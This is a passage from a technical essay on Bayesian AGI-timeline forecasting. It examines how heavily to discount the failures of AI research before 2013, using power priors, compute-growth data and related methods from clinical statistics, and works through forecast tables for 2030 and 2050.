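dA/dt = δ × L × A^φ

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, δ is a constant, and φ describes whether earlier progress makes further progress easier or harder. If φ is below 1, as evidence from twentieth-century research suggests, each 1% increase in total research eventually raises A by a fixed percentage. Davidson then assumes that every 1% rise in A has the same chance of producing AGI.

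In this version, the number of trials in a year depends on how fast the field is growing, not on its size. If AI research has grown at a steady rate since 1956, a year in the 1960s contains as many trials as a year in the 2020s, and a0 is 1. Davidson assumes steady growth, so his researcher-year forecasts don't discount the early decades.

A discount appears only if the field's growth accelerated. If the field grew at 4.3% a year before 2013 and has grown at 11.4% a year since then, an old year would be worth ln(1.043)/ln(1.114), or 0.39, of a new one. The first rate is Davidson's figure for all American research from 1930 to 2014, and the second is the annual growth in peer-reviewed AI papers over the two decades to 2019. These rates only illustrate the calculation, because the first is not specific to AI and the second partly covers the old era.

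A forecaster who instead thinks that each researcher-year has the same chance of producing AGI gets a much lower weight. With steady growth of 11.4% throughout, an average year before 2013 had 0.07 times as many researchers as an average year since. Counting researchers instead of percentage increases therefore lowers the weight from 1 to 0.07, even though the growth figures are the same.

There is better evidence on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI system. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated it for 123 milestone systems going back to 1952. Training compute doubled every 19.6 months across the 26 systems published before 2012, close to the rate at which computer chips were improving. From 2012 to early 2022 it doubled every 5.7 months. The break is not sharp, and the estimates barely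 change if the new era starts in 2010.

Growth has stayed fast since then. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. For notable models of all kinds since 2010, the dashboard's headline figure is 4.4-fold a year and its regression table gives 4.7-fold, which correspond to doubling every 5.6 and 5.4 months. Compute grew at a similar pace between AlexNet, which took about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations to train in 2012, and xAI's Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10²⁶ in 2025. That is thirty doublings in less than thirteen years.

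If each doubling has the same chance of producing AGI, the weight of an old year is the new doubling time divided by the old one. A new doubling time of 5.2 months and an old one of 19.6 months give a weight of 0.27. Most other combinations of these sources give weights between 0.24 and 0.29, or 14 to 16 effective years, depending on whether the old trend ends in 2010 or 2012 and which recent figure the forecaster uses.

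The uncertainty is larger than that narrow range suggests. Sevilla and colleagues give an interval of 15.6 to 25.0 months for the old doubling time, which alone would put the weight anywhere from about 0.21 to 0.37. They also review an earlier analysis by OpenAI researchers, which found a doubling time of only 3.4 months from 2012 to 2018. That would give a weight of 0.17. The largest models after late 2015 may have formed a separate trend with a doubling time of 9.9 months, which would give 0.51, but that trend rests on 16 models and Sevilla and colleagues were not confident that it was really separate.

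The choice between percentages and absolute amounts matters even more for computing power than for researchers. Training Grok 4 took about a billion times as much computation as training AlexNet. A forecaster who gives every arithmetic operation the same chance of producing AGI must set a0 to practically zero, since almost all the computation in the history of AI is recent. Davidson prefers percentages because his uncertainty about how much computation AGI needs spans many orders of magnitude, and he expects each doubling to bring similar progress. The weight of 0.27 depends on that argument as well as on the data.

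Training compute is also an awkward measure of AI research before 2012. Much of that research concerned programs that people wrote by hand and did not train, so the trend omits it. The trend also omits new ideas, which may have been scarcer than computing power.

Finally, a0 sets the weight of old years relative to new ones, but not the weight of either relative to the years in the initial prior. Davidson calibrates his researcher-year version so that a field growing at 4.3% a year gets one trial per calendar year. On that scale, each old year in the example above is one trial and each new year is 2.6. With N = 100, the chance of AGI by 2050 is then 24% if the faster growth continues. Counting each new year as one trial and each old year as 0.39 keeps the same ratio but gives 15%. A forecaster who keeps N = 100 and only lowers a0 is therefore assuming that research since 2013 has gone at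 the ordinary pace and that earlier research was unusually slow.

### Assuming a difference between the eras

Statisticians have also derived a0 from how much two sets of data differ. They usually combine studies with a hierarchical model, in which each study has its own true value and these values come from one bell curve. The variance of the curve, τ², measures how much the true values vary between studies.

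Chen and Ibrahim worked out when a hierarchical model and a power prior agree. In the simplest case, the measurements follow a normal distribution and the analyst knows how noisy they are. If the analyst also starts with no view about where the bell curve is centred, the two methods give the same posterior for the new study exactly when

a0 = 1 / (1 + 2τ²n0/σ0²)

where n0 is the number of old measurements and σ0² is the variance of one of them around its true value.

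The formula compares two sources of error in using the average of the old measurements to estimate the new true value. Random noise gives that average a variance of σ0²/n0, and the expected squared gap between the two studies' true values is 2τ². The weight a0 is one half when these are equal and 1 when the studies have the same true value. A larger old study gets a lower weight per measurement, and its effective size can never exceed σ0²/(2τ²) however many measurements it contains. Chen and Ibrahim consider this desirable, because an old study should not dominate a new one just because it is large.

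They tried the method on the two AZT trials, using an approximate version for yes-or-no outcomes. They estimated the variation between the trials from the data and obtained a weight of 0.415, so the 823 patients in the old trial counted as about 342. With this weight, the estimated treatment effect was −0.34, which matches the hierarchical model to two decimal places. The estimate was −0.06 without the old trial and −0.38 with it at full weight. They recommend using such a value as a starting point and then trying others.

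For AGI, the record has only two eras and no successes in either, so forecasters can't estimate τ² this way and have to assume a value. Suppose the chance of AGI was 0.3% a year in the old era and the annual chance typically differs between eras by 0.7 percentage points. The formula then gives a0 = 0.52 if the noise is calculated from an annual chance of 0.3%, and 0.78 if it is calculated from 1%. With rare events, the amount of noise depends on the chance, so a formula that assumes constant noise is unreliable here.

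Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, offers a formula that applies more widely:

a0 = d / (2·N0·D + d)

N0 is again the number of old observations. The model has d unknown parameters, and here d = 1 because the only unknown is the annual chance of AGI. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two eras for a single observation. If the annual chance was p0 in the old era and is p now, then

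D = p0 × ln(p0/p) + (1 − p0) × ln((1 − p0)/(1 − p))

Reznik looks for the weight that gives the best predictions of the new data. He scores a prediction by its log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. The part of the expected loss that depends on a0 is

a0 × (N0·D + d/2) − (d/2) × ln(a0)

The first term is the error introduced by using old data. It includes N0·D because the old data centre the prior on the wrong value, and d/2 because the old data are noisy. The second term falls as a0 rises, because more data make the estimate more precise. Setting the slope of the whole expression to zero gives the formula.

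The table below applies it to the 56 old years, with an assumed old chance of 0.3% a year.

| Present annual chance | D | a0 | Effective years | Most effective years an old record of any length could supply | Old chance divided by present chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0034 | 0.72 | 41 | 147 | 0.30 |
| 3% | 0.0205 | 0.30 | 17 | 24 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.0915 | 0.09 | 5 | 5 | 0.03 |

For a present chance of 3%, for example, 2 × 56 × 0.0205 is 2.29, and 1/(1 + 2.29) is 0.30. The fifth column is d/(2D), the limit of the effective years as the old record grows.

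The last column shows the weight that follows from treating an old year as a fixed fraction of a new one. In every row it is roughly a third of Reznik's weight, or a little more. A forecaster who knows that an old year had a tenth of the present chance can count each old failure as a tenth of a failure. Reznik's formula instead treats the old data as a possibly misleading sample and gives the weight at which the harm from the mismatch balances the benefit of extra data. It is hard to distinguish a chance of 0.3% from one of 1% with only fifty-six observations, so the mismatch does little harm and the weight stays high. The lower weight is more appropriate for a forecaster with a definite view of the ratio between the old and present chances.

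According to Reznik's result, the exact weight need not matter much. Using twice the best weight raises log loss by about 0.15, which is like giving the actual outcomes a probability about 14% lower on average. Larger errors do matter, and overweighting is worse than underweighting. By his formula, using a weight of 0.30 raises log loss by 0.14 when the best weight is 0.72, and by 0.59 when the best weight is 0.09.

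Reznik also finds that, to a good approximation, it is best to keep a0 constant as new data arrive, as long as the new chance stays the same. The growing number of new observations already dilutes the old ones, so reducing a0 as well would discount them twice. By that reasoning, an AGI forecaster need not lower a0 each year.

The AGI record is far from meeting the conditions for these results, though. The general proof requires a large effective old sample and a much larger new one, but here there are 5 to 41 effective old years and only 14 new ones. Reznik has a version for yes-or-no data that works with a small new sample, but its error still shrinks only as the effective old sample grows. His numerical checks came within 2% to 11% of the exact answer, but they used old data with success rates of at least 20%, and even the smallest old sample would contain about 15 successes on average.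 By comparison, 56 years at 0.3% a year would contain an average of 0.17 successes.

The initial prior is a more serious problem, because Reznik's analysis assumes that the old data far outweigh it. With N = 100, the prior contains 99 imaginary failures, more than the 56 real ones. If the present chance is 3%, the prior and the 14 recent failures already make the estimate for next year too low, at 1/114, or 0.9%, and every old failure the forecaster adds lowers it further. The best weight for the old failures is then 0, although the formula recommends 0.30.

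The forecaster is trying to find the present chance of AGI, but the formula requires that chance as an input. Someone who knew it was 3% a year could calculate that AGI has a 52% chance of arriving by the end of 2050 without using the old record.

### Trading bias against variance

Economists often have to forecast after a structural break, a lasting change in the process that generates their data. A new central bank policy, for instance, can alter the relationship between interest rates and inflation. Pesaran and Timmermann (2007), in *Selection of estimation window in the presence of breaks*, showed that keeping some of the data from before the break can give better forecasts than discarding all of it.

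Including older data biases an estimate towards conditions that no longer hold, but the larger sample reduces the estimate's variance, which measures how much it would vary from one sample to another. The average squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, so a little bias is worth accepting if it removes a lot of variance. This favours keeping old data when the break was small or recent.

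In *Optimal forecasts in the presence of structural breaks*, Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich (2013) derived a weight for each observation instead of a cut-off date. With a single sharp break, all observations on the same side of it should have the same weight, as they do in a power prior with one a0. If conditions change continuously, the best weights decline steadily with age. A forecaster who thinks AI research improved gradually, with no turning point around 2012, could take that as a reason to give each older year less weight.

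The simplest way to apply this to AGI is to estimate the annual chance as the weighted number of successes divided by the weighted number of years. Using p0 and p for the old and present chances, the average squared error of that estimate is

[(56a0)² × (p − p0)² + 56a0² × p0(1 − p0) + 14p(1 − p)] / (14 + 56a0)²

The first term in the numerator comes from bias and the other two from variance. The error is smallest when

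a0 = p(1 − p) / [56(p − p0)² + p0(1 − p0)]

or at a0 = 1 if this comes to more than 1. The table again assumes an old chance of 0.3%. The errors are the square roots of the average squared errors, in percentage points.

| Present annual chance | Best a0 | Error with old years ignored | Error with old years at full weight | Error at best a0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3% | 0.66 | 4.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
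| 10% | 0.17 | 8.0 | 7.9 | 6.2 |

Ignoring the old years is never the best choice in this table. Even if the chance of AGI is now more than thirty times what it was, counting the old years in full gives slightly smaller errors than dropping them. Fourteen years are too few to estimate the chance of a rare event.

For normally distributed data with equal noise in both eras, minimising squared error gives the same weight as Reznik's formula with d = 1. It also matches Chen and Ibrahim's formula if the actual squared gap replaces the expected one. For rare events, however, this method gives higher weights (1, 0.66 and 0.17) than Reznik's (0.72, 0.30 and 0.09). Reznik expected squared-error scoring to produce a similar trade-off with different numbers.

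Squared error is a poor score for this problem, though, because it rates an estimate of 0 as nearly perfect when the true value is 1%, even though an estimate of 0 implies that AGI will never arrive. Since neither era contains a success, the weighted success rate is 0 whatever the value of a0. The errors in the table are averages over many imaginary histories, including some in which AGI arrived decades ago.

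Davidson's initial prior solves the problem of zero estimates, but it also removes much of the reason for keeping old data. Its 99 imaginary failures already make the forecast stable, so adding old years reduces the variance much less than the table suggests. AGI forecasters also can't test their weights against hundreds of later observations, as economists can. The econometric work therefore gives a good reason not to discard the old era automatically, but little help in choosing the size of the discount.

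### Settling on a range

The methods based on the difference between eras and on forecast error both require the present chance of AGI as an input, so neither can set a0 by itself. They are more useful as rough checks. By either method, a forecaster who thinks the annual chance has risen only from 0.3% to 1% can count the old years nearly in full with little harm to the forecast, while one who thinks it has risen to 10% would need to discount them heavily.

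Inputs are the better starting point, because other people can check the data and the forecaster can choose the weight without first deciding how likely AGI is. Training compute gives a weight of about 0.27, and the illustrative research growth rates give 0.39. The forecaster then has to use judgement to adjust the weight for what these measures leave out. The weight should be lower for someone who thinks the hand-written programs of the old era could never have led to AGI, and higher for someone who thinks the main obstacle has always been a shortage of ideas, which researchers were looking for in both eras.

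A central weight of 0.25, with a range from 0.1 to 0.5, is reasonable. It makes the old record worth 14 recent years, with a range from about 6 to 28. The lower end is close to the weight obtained by counting researchers, and the upper end is close to the weight from the slowest of the recent compute trends. These limits are a judgement, and some forecasters would choose weights outside them. A forecaster who weights years by total computation would choose a number near 0, and one who assumes steady growth in research would choose 1, so forecasts at both extremes should accompany the range.

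Most of the disagreement about a0 comes from assumptions that the input data cannot test, such as whether progress follows percentage increases or absolute amounts. Reporting forecasts for a range of values lets readers find the one that matches their own assumptions, whereas a single figure such as 0.27 would suggest that the data had determined a0.

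## Letting the data set the discount

Statisticians in medicine often avoid picking a0 by hand. Instead, they give an old trial more weight the more closely its results match those of the new one. Chen and colleagues call this dynamic borrowing. It needs both data sets because, as Chen and Ibrahim point out, old data alone usually contain little information about a0.

The normalized power prior, the commensurate prior and the robust mixture prior all adapt the discount to the data, but all three work poorly when neither data set contains a success. An AGI forecaster who used them to set the weight on the years before 2013 would face this problem.

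### Treating the weight as unknown

The most direct approach is to give a0 a prior of its own, such as a uniform prior from 0 to 1, and estimate it along with p, the annual chance of success. Ibrahim and Chen originally did this by multiplying the power prior by the prior for a0 and then updating on the new data. *A note on the power prior* (Neuenschwander, Branson and Spiegelhalter, 2009) showed that this standard method is inappropriate.

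The problem comes from a constant factor in the likelihood of the old data. Suppose five of ten patients in an old trial recovered. An analyst can write the likelihood for the exact order of recoveries and failures, or for the total of five. There are 252 possible orders, so the second likelihood is 252 times the first for every value of the recovery probability p. Both contain the same evidence about p, and they give the same posterior when a0 is fixed. When a0 is unknown, the factor becomes 252^a0, which rises from 1 at a0 = 0 to 252 at a0 = 1. An analyst who uses the total therefore gets much more support for a high a0 than one who uses the order.

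Ye, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Normalized Power Prior Bayesian Analysis*, found large effects of this kind in real data. They tested whether a river site in Virginia met a standard for acidity, using 16 recent measurements and 62 from the previous nine years. Three versions of the original method gave probabilities of 0.20, 0.39 and 0.997 that the site met the standard.

For the AGI record, with Laplace's uniform initial prior, the area under the old likelihood raised to the power a0 is 1/(1 + 56a0), which is 1 at a0 = 0 and 1/57 at a0 = 1. The original method would therefore give 57 times as much weight to ignoring the old era as to counting it in full, before the forecaster had looked at any year after 2012 and regardless of whether the eras are alike.

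The remedy, which Yuyan Duan and colleagues proposed in 2006, is to divide by this area, written C(a0):

normalized power prior = [(likelihood of the old data)^a0 × initial prior / C(a0)] × prior for a0

The part in square brackets now has a total probability of one for every a0. Any constant in the likelihood appears both above and below the line and cancels. The old data also can't change the forecaster's belief about a0 until there are new data to compare them with. Once the new data arrive, the update is

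posterior for a0 ∝ prior for a0 × probability of the new data given a0

so a value of a0 gains support if the old data, at that weight, would have predicted the new data well. At the Virginia site, the normalized version gave a probability of 0.49.

Ye and colleagues also tested the method on simulated yes-or-no data, with 30 new observations and between 15 and 60 old ones. When the old and new success rates were close, its errors were about as small as those from pooling. The errors grew as the gap widened, but when the gap was large enough, the weight on the old data fell towards zero and the errors returned to about the level of an analysis that ignored the old data. The success rates in the new data were 20% and 50%, so there were plenty of successes to help detect a difference.

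### Why a perfect match proves so little

Even when two data sets match exactly and both are huge, the estimate of a0 does not settle at 1. In *Normalized power priors always discount historical data*, Pawel, Aust and colleagues (2022) proved this for normally distributed measurements and, approximately, for yes-or-no data. If the prior for a0 is a beta distribution with parameters p and q, matching data can move it at most to about Beta(p + ½, q). A uniform prior, which has a mean of 0.50, can reach a mean of only 0.60.

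One example compares two drugs for a bacterial infection of the gut. The ratio of the outcome rates was 1.16 in a trial with 535 patients and 1.17 in another with 629. Although the two ratios were almost identical, the posterior for a0 hardly differed from the uniform prior.

The reason is easiest to see for two trials of equal size. Let σ² be the variance of each trial's estimate. Discounting the old trial to a weight of a0 raises its variance to σ²/a0, so the predicted variance of the new estimate is σ² + σ²/a0. This is 2σ² at full weight and 5σ² at quarter weight. If the new estimate equals the old one, its predicted probability density is √(5/2), or about 1.6, times as high at full weight as at quarter weight. That factor is the same for a hundred patients as for a million, because σ² cancels.

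More generally, Pawel and colleagues liken estimating a0 to estimating how much true values vary from one study to another. For that purpose each study counts as one observation, however many patients it has, so two studies provide only two observations. Hobbs, Sargent and Carlin (2012), in *Commensurate Priors for Incorporating Historical Information in Clinical Trials*, similarly call variation between studies notoriously difficult to assess from a small number of them.

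Conflict between the old and new data can move a0 much further than agreement can. In *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior*, Shen, Carvalho and colleagues (2023) proved that if the two data sets differ by any fixed amount and both keep growing in the same proportion, the posterior for a0 concentrates at zero. This need not be a fault, since by Reznik's formula the best weight also falls towards zero as the old record grows. In smaller samples the response can be weak. Pawel and colleagues found that when the old estimate was three standard errors from a perfectly precise new one, the posterior for a0 had only a slight peak, at around 0.1.

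Since the data change a0 so little when the old and new results agree, the prior for a0 matters a lot. Shen and colleagues therefore propose choosing it by working backwards from the posterior the analyst wants. The analyst sets the largest tolerable difference between the old and new results. A computer then searches for the Beta prior that brings a0 close to 1 if the results match exactly and close to 0 if they differ by that maximum.

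For 30 old and 30 new yes-or-no observations, a maximum difference of 60 percentage points leads to a Beta(1.7, 0.5) prior, whose mean of 0.77 favours pooling. A maximum of 20 points leads to Beta(3.2, 3.3), which is centred near 0.5 because 30 observations can't reliably distinguish a difference of 20 points from none. Shen and colleagues also tried choosing the prior that minimises average squared error. In an example with normally distributed data, this reduced the error by 5% to 12% compared with a uniform prior.

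An AGI forecaster would want to detect differences of two or three percentage points in the annual chance of success from 14 new observations. The weight would probably end up near one half again, for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Giving each era its own chance of success

The power prior assumes the same chance of success, p, in both eras and gives the old evidence less weight. The commensurate prior lets the chance of success differ between eras and adds a belief about how close the two values are. Hobbs, Carlin and colleagues developed the commensurate prior in *Hierarchical Commensurate and Power Prior Models for Adaptive Incorporation of Historical Information* to handle conflict between old and new trials, and the 2012 paper extended it to a wider range of statistical models.

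For yes-or-no outcomes, *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* sets it up on the scale of log-odds, where the log-odds of p is ln(p/(1 − p)). The present value follows a bell curve centred on the old one:

present log-odds ~ Normal(old log-odds, variance 1/τ)

The number τ measures how close the present chance is to the old one. If τ is large, the two chances must be almost the same, and the old data strongly influence the estimate. If τ is near zero, the two chances are almost unrelated.

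The analyst usually doesn't know τ, so it gets a prior too. This is often a spike-and-slab prior, which puts some probability on a narrow range of high values (the spike) and spreads the rest over low values (the slab). The data then shift belief between the old and new parameters being nearly identical and their being only loosely connected. In the software package that Alt and colleagues describe, the default spike is at τ = 200 and has 10% probability. The slab is roughly flat between 0 and 3 and then tails off.

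Suppose the old annual chance of AGI was 0.3%. At τ = 200, the present annual chance has a 95% probability of being between 0.26% and 0.34%. At τ = 1, that range widens to between 0.04% and 2.1%. Averaged over the whole default prior, the probability that the annual chance has risen to 3% or more is only about 1.3%.

These defaults suit regression problems in medicine, and Alt and colleagues say that the choice depends on the problem. But changing τ would not remove the main difficulty for AGI, because the bell curve would still be centred on no change. It assigns the same probability to a tenfold fall in the odds of success since 2012 as to a tenfold rise. Hardly anyone who wants to discount the old era believes that. They argue that deep learning, more researchers and far more computing power have made success more likely.

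A related method, the potential bias model, has the same feature. Ohigashi, Murasaki and Gosho explain in *Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data* (2026) that the model treats the old value as the present value plus a bias, and uses a prior that pulls small biases strongly towards zero while leaving large ones almost unchanged. This is sensible when the old patients received the same standard treatment as the new ones and there is no reason to expect a difference in either direction.

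The mathematics does not require the present log-odds to be centred on the old value. A forecaster could centre them 2.33 higher, which corresponds to a rise from 0.3% to 3%, and use τ to express doubt about the size of the rise. The forecast would then depend heavily on the size of that shift, which the forecaster would have to justify.

### Mixing two priors

The robust mixture prior comes from Schmidli, Gsteiger and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors in Clinical Trials with Historical Control Information*. It is a weighted average of two complete priors. The informative one uses the old data and the vague one does not:

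mixture prior = w × informative prior + (1 − w) × vague prior

The analyst chooses the starting weight w. After the new data arrive, the weight on the informative prior becomes

w* = w × Z_I / [w × Z_I + (1 − w) × Z_V]

where Z_I and Z_V are the probabilities that the informative and vague priors gave to the new data. If the informative prior predicted them three times as well, a starting weight of 50% rises to 75%. The final forecast is the average of the two separate forecasts, with weights w* and 1 − w*.

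In medicine, the informative prior normally comes from several old trials and already allows for variation between them. AGI forecasting has only one old era, so the simplest version uses all 56 failures in the informative prior and none in the vague one. This is a normalized power prior in which a0 can only be 0 or 1, which suits the view that the old years are either fully relevant or irrelevant.

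Weber and Calderazzo (2024) point out that the analyst must choose the centre and spread of the vague prior as well as w. These choices affect w*, which depends on how well the vague prior predicted the new data. If the vague prior predicted something very different from what happened, the informative prior gains a lot of weight, even if its own prediction was not especially good.

### Two eras with nothing but failures

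The AGI calculation is short enough to do by hand. With one virtual success and an old era at weight a0, the forecaster enters 2013 with a Beta(1, N − 1 + 56a0) distribution for p. The probability of 14 failures in a row is then

(N − 1 + 56a0) / (N − 1 + 56a0 + 14)

which is also what the general formula of Ye and colleagues for yes-or-no data gives when there are no successes. With Laplace's prior, N is 2. At a0 = 0 the probability of the 14 failures is 1/15, or 6.7%, and at a0 = 1 it is 57/71, or 80%. The new failures therefore favour counting the old era in full over ignoring it, by about 12 to 1.

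The table gives the resulting forecasts, which are new calculations. The normalized power prior uses a uniform prior for a0, and the mixture starts with equal weights on its two components.

| First-trial probability | Treatment of the old era | Effect of the 14 new failures | AGI by end of 2030 | AGI by end of 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | Ignored | none | 21.1% | 61.5% |
| 1/2 | Normalized power prior | mean of a0 moves from 0.50 to 0.58 | 8.6% | 35.2% |
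| 1/2 | Robust mixture | pooled component moves from 50% to 92% | 6.5% | 28.0% |
| 1/2 | Counted in full | none | 5.3% | 25.3% |
| 1/100 | Ignored | none | 3.4% | 17.5% |
| 1/100 | Normalized power prior | mean of a0 stays at 0.50 | 2.8% | 14.7% |
| 1/100 | Robust mixture | pooled component moves from 50% to 51% | 2.9% | 14.9% |
| 1/100 | Counted in full | none | 2.3% | 12.4% |

With Laplace's prior, the two adaptive methods give very different results from the same evidence. The mixture moves to 92% because it compares only a0 = 0 and a0 = 1. The normalized power prior also includes every value in between, and most of these give the 14 new failures nearly as high a probability as a0 = 1 does. At a0 = 0.25, for example, the probability is already 52%.

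The 12 to 1 ratio mostly reflects how bad Laplace's prior is, rather than how similar the two eras are. A forecaster who ignored the old era and used that prior in 2013 would have given AGI a 93% chance of arriving by the end of 2026. The old failures improve the prediction by correcting this optimism, and 56 failures from almost any difficult project would have done the same.

With N = 100, the initial prior is already cautious, and the apparent evidence almost disappears. The probability of the 14 failures is 88% if the old era is ignored and 92% if it is counted in full, a ratio of 1.05 to 1. The forecasts in the lower half of the table fall between the two extremes because of the starting beliefs about a0.

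A forecaster can also create strong evidence by accident. Suppose the informative prior in the mixture uses N = 100 and all 56 old failures, but the vague prior is uniform, a common default for a probability. The 14 new failures then favour the informative prior by almost 14 to 1, and its weight rises from 50% to 93%. Most of that increase comes from using a different initial prior in each component, the sensitivity that Weber and Calderazzo describe.

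Waiting for more data would not help much. If N = 100, the ratio in favour of pooling cannot exceed 155/99, or 1.57 to 1, however many more years pass without AGI. The mean of a0 under the normalized power prior would approach 0.54, or 0.66 with Laplace's prior. These limits differ a little from the 0.60 that follows from the theorem of Pawel and colleagues, because their calculation for yes-or-no data relies on an approximation that requires some successes.

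A higher a0 always makes further failures more probable, so no additional year without AGI can support a discount. Pawel and colleagues mention a practical alternative to the normalized power prior, called empirical Bayes, in which the analyst uses the a0 that makes the new data most probable. For AGI, this gives a0 = 1 for every N above 1. The forecaster would then count the 1960s in full even when the evidence favors doing so by only 1.05 to 1.

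Even the arrival of AGI would not settle whether to discount the old era. If researchers built AGI in 2027, the complete new record of 14 failures and one success would favour ignoring the old era by only 1.4 to 1 with N = 100. With Laplace's prior, it would still favour pooling by 2.7 to 1, because that prior implied that AGI would arrive much earlier.

The data are no more informative under the commensurate prior. If the old annual chance was 0.3%, the 14 failures had a probability of 95.9% at τ = 200, which holds the present chance almost equal to the old one. At τ = 1, which allows much larger changes, the probability was 93.7%. The ratio is 1.02 to 1 in favour of the two chances being close.

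### A tenfold rise would look the same

All of these methods treat an unbroken run of failures in each era as agreement between the eras. But a forecaster should expect two such runs even if the yearly chance of success has risen a great deal, as long as it is still low.

Suppose the annual chance of AGI was 0.3% in the old era and, before looking at the new era, a forecaster considers it equally likely that the chance stayed the same or rose to 3% at the start of 2013. Fourteen years in a row without AGI have a probability of 0.997¹⁴, or 95.9%, if the chance stayed the same, and 0.97¹⁴, or 65.3%, if it rose. This evidence favours no change by about 1.5 to 1, so the probability of a tenfold rise falls from 50% to 41%.

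The forecast is a weighted average of the forecasts under the two hypotheses. With no change, the chance of AGI is 1.2% by the end of 2030 and 7.0% by the end of 2050. With a tenfold rise, the chances are 11.5% and 51.9%. The weighted average is 5.4% by 2030 and 25% by 2050, both more than three times what a forecaster sure that nothing changed would give.

The result depends heavily on the starting odds, as these new calculations show.

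| Probability of a tenfold rise before the new data | After 14 failures | AGI by end of 2030 | AGI by end of 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 1.9% | 10.1% |
| 50% | 41% | 5.4% | 25.1% |
| 90% | 86% | 10.0% | 45.6% |

Someone who started with a 10% probability of a tenfold rise and someone who started with 90% still disagree almost completely after fourteen years of shared evidence. The new era would have to last about 107 years without AGI to bring that probability from 50% down to 5%.

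The example simplifies real beliefs by assuming that the forecaster knows the old chance exactly and that the present chance has only two possible values. Allowing for a hundredfold rise, to an annual chance of 30%, would change the result somewhat, because the probability of 14 failures in a row would then be only 0.7%. The new record can therefore rule out the most dramatic claims about deep learning, but it provides little evidence against moderate claims, which are enough to make a large difference by 2050.

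These methods can detect a difference between eras when the data contain successes. Suppose a forecaster counted lesser AI milestones instead of AGI and found that 3 of the 56 old years and 7 of the 14 new years contained one. With a uniform initial prior, these invented counts would favour ignoring the old era over pooling by about 350 to 1. A real study would need a list of milestones that does not depend on hindsight, and an argument that the rate of milestones rises and falls with the chance of AGI. That link is not obvious, since a field can produce many impressive results without getting close to its final goal.

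So the case for a discount has to come from evidence other than the years without AGI, such as the growth of training compute and research effort, or the change of method after 2012. A forecaster who puts a uniform prior on a0 and reports the posterior mean of 0.58 has used none of this evidence. That number comes from the uniform prior and the optimism of Laplace's rule, and it would be the same if researchers had made no progress since 1956.

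## How far the discount moves the probability of AGI by 2030 and 2050

A forecaster who gives the years before 2013 a weight of 0.25, within a range from 0.1 to 0.5, can now check how much this choice matters. The table below shows the forecast for those three weights and for the two extremes. All the figures are new calculations from the discounted formula with one virtual success:

m / (N − 1 + 56a0 + 14 + m)

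| First-trial probability | AGI by end of | a0 = 1 | a0 = 0.5 | a0 = 0.25 | a0 = 0.1 | a0 = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 2030 | 5.3% | 8.5% | 12.1% | 16.3% | 21.1% |
| 1/2 | 2050 | 25.3% | 35.8% | 45.3% | 53.8% | 61.5% |
| 1/50 | 2030 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 4.9% | 5.5% | 6.0% |
| 1/50 | 2050 | 16.8% | 20.9% | 23.8% | 25.9% | 27.6% |
| 1/100 | 2030 | 2.3% | 2.8% | 3.1% | 3.3% | 3.4% |
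| 1/100 | 2050 | 12.4% | 14.5% | 15.9% | 16.8% | 17.5% |
| 1/300 | 2030 | 1.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| 1/300 | 2050 | 6.1% | 6.6% | 6.8% | 7.0% | 7.1% |
| 1/1,000 | 2030 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 1/1,000 | 2050 | 2.2% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |

Within Davidson's preferred range for the first-trial probability, from 1/1,000 to 1/100, the discount makes little difference. Even ignoring the old era completely adds at most 1.1 percentage points to the forecast for 2030 and 5.1 points to the forecast for 2050. The first-trial probability matters much more, so a forecaster with limited time should spend most of it on estimating that. With the old era weighted at 0.25, raising the first-trial probability from 1/300 to 1/100 increases the forecast for 2050 from 6.8% to 15.9%.

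Laplace's prior is the exception. With it, the probability of AGI by 2050 ranges from 25% to 62% depending on the weight given to old evidence, and even weights between 0.1 and 0.5 produce forecasts that differ by as much as 18 percentage points.

### Why the discount matters only to an optimist

Dividing the forecast that ignores the old era by the forecast that counts it in full gives

(N + 69 + m) / (N + 13 + m) = 1 + 56 / (N + 13 + m)

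In the last fraction, 56 is the number of old failures, and the denominator contains the N − 1 imaginary failures in the initial prior, the 14 real failures since 2013 and the m years ahead. The old failures make a large difference only when they exceed the total in the denominator, which requires a small N.

For 2030, the ratio is 3.9 with Laplace's prior, 1.48 with N = 100, 1.18 with N = 300 and 1.06 with N = 1,000. Ignoring the old era at least doubles the forecast for 2030 only if N is 39 or less, and the forecast for 2050 only if N is 19 or less. Both thresholds require a first-trial probability above 1/50, which Davidson thinks would be difficult to justify.

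The ratio is smaller for later dates because m is in the denominator. Over the next hundred years, with N = 100, the forecast is 37% with the old era at full weight and 47% without it, a ratio of 1.26.

Ignoring 56 failures also has the same effect as subtracting 56 from N. Someone who starts at 1/100 and ignores the old era makes the same forecast as someone who starts at 1/44 and counts every year. If the old era gets a weight of 0.25, the equivalent starting point is 1/58. A forecaster can check the discount by asking whether 1/58 would have seemed too optimistic in 1956. If so, the discount may still be right, but the forecaster needs to believe that the early years were poor tests.

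The same formula gives a median date for AGI, because the chance reaches one half when m equals the total number of failures, real and imaginary. With N = 100, the median is 2195 (169 years away) if the old era counts in full, 2153 (127 years) at a weight of 0.25, and 2139 (113 years) if the forecaster ignores it. Ignoring the old era brings the median 56 years closer but still leaves it more than a century away.

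### Fewer virtual successes make the discount matter more

These results all use one virtual success. With a lower v each failure counts for more, so removing failures changes more. For a general v, the initial prior is a Beta distribution with parameters v and v(N − 1). The number of failures, imaginary and real, is then

b = v(N − 1) + 56a0 + 14

and the chance that the next year fails is b/(b + v). Each further failure adds one to b. Multiplying the chances for all m years and subtracting the product from one gives the forecast. The table shows the results for N = 100.

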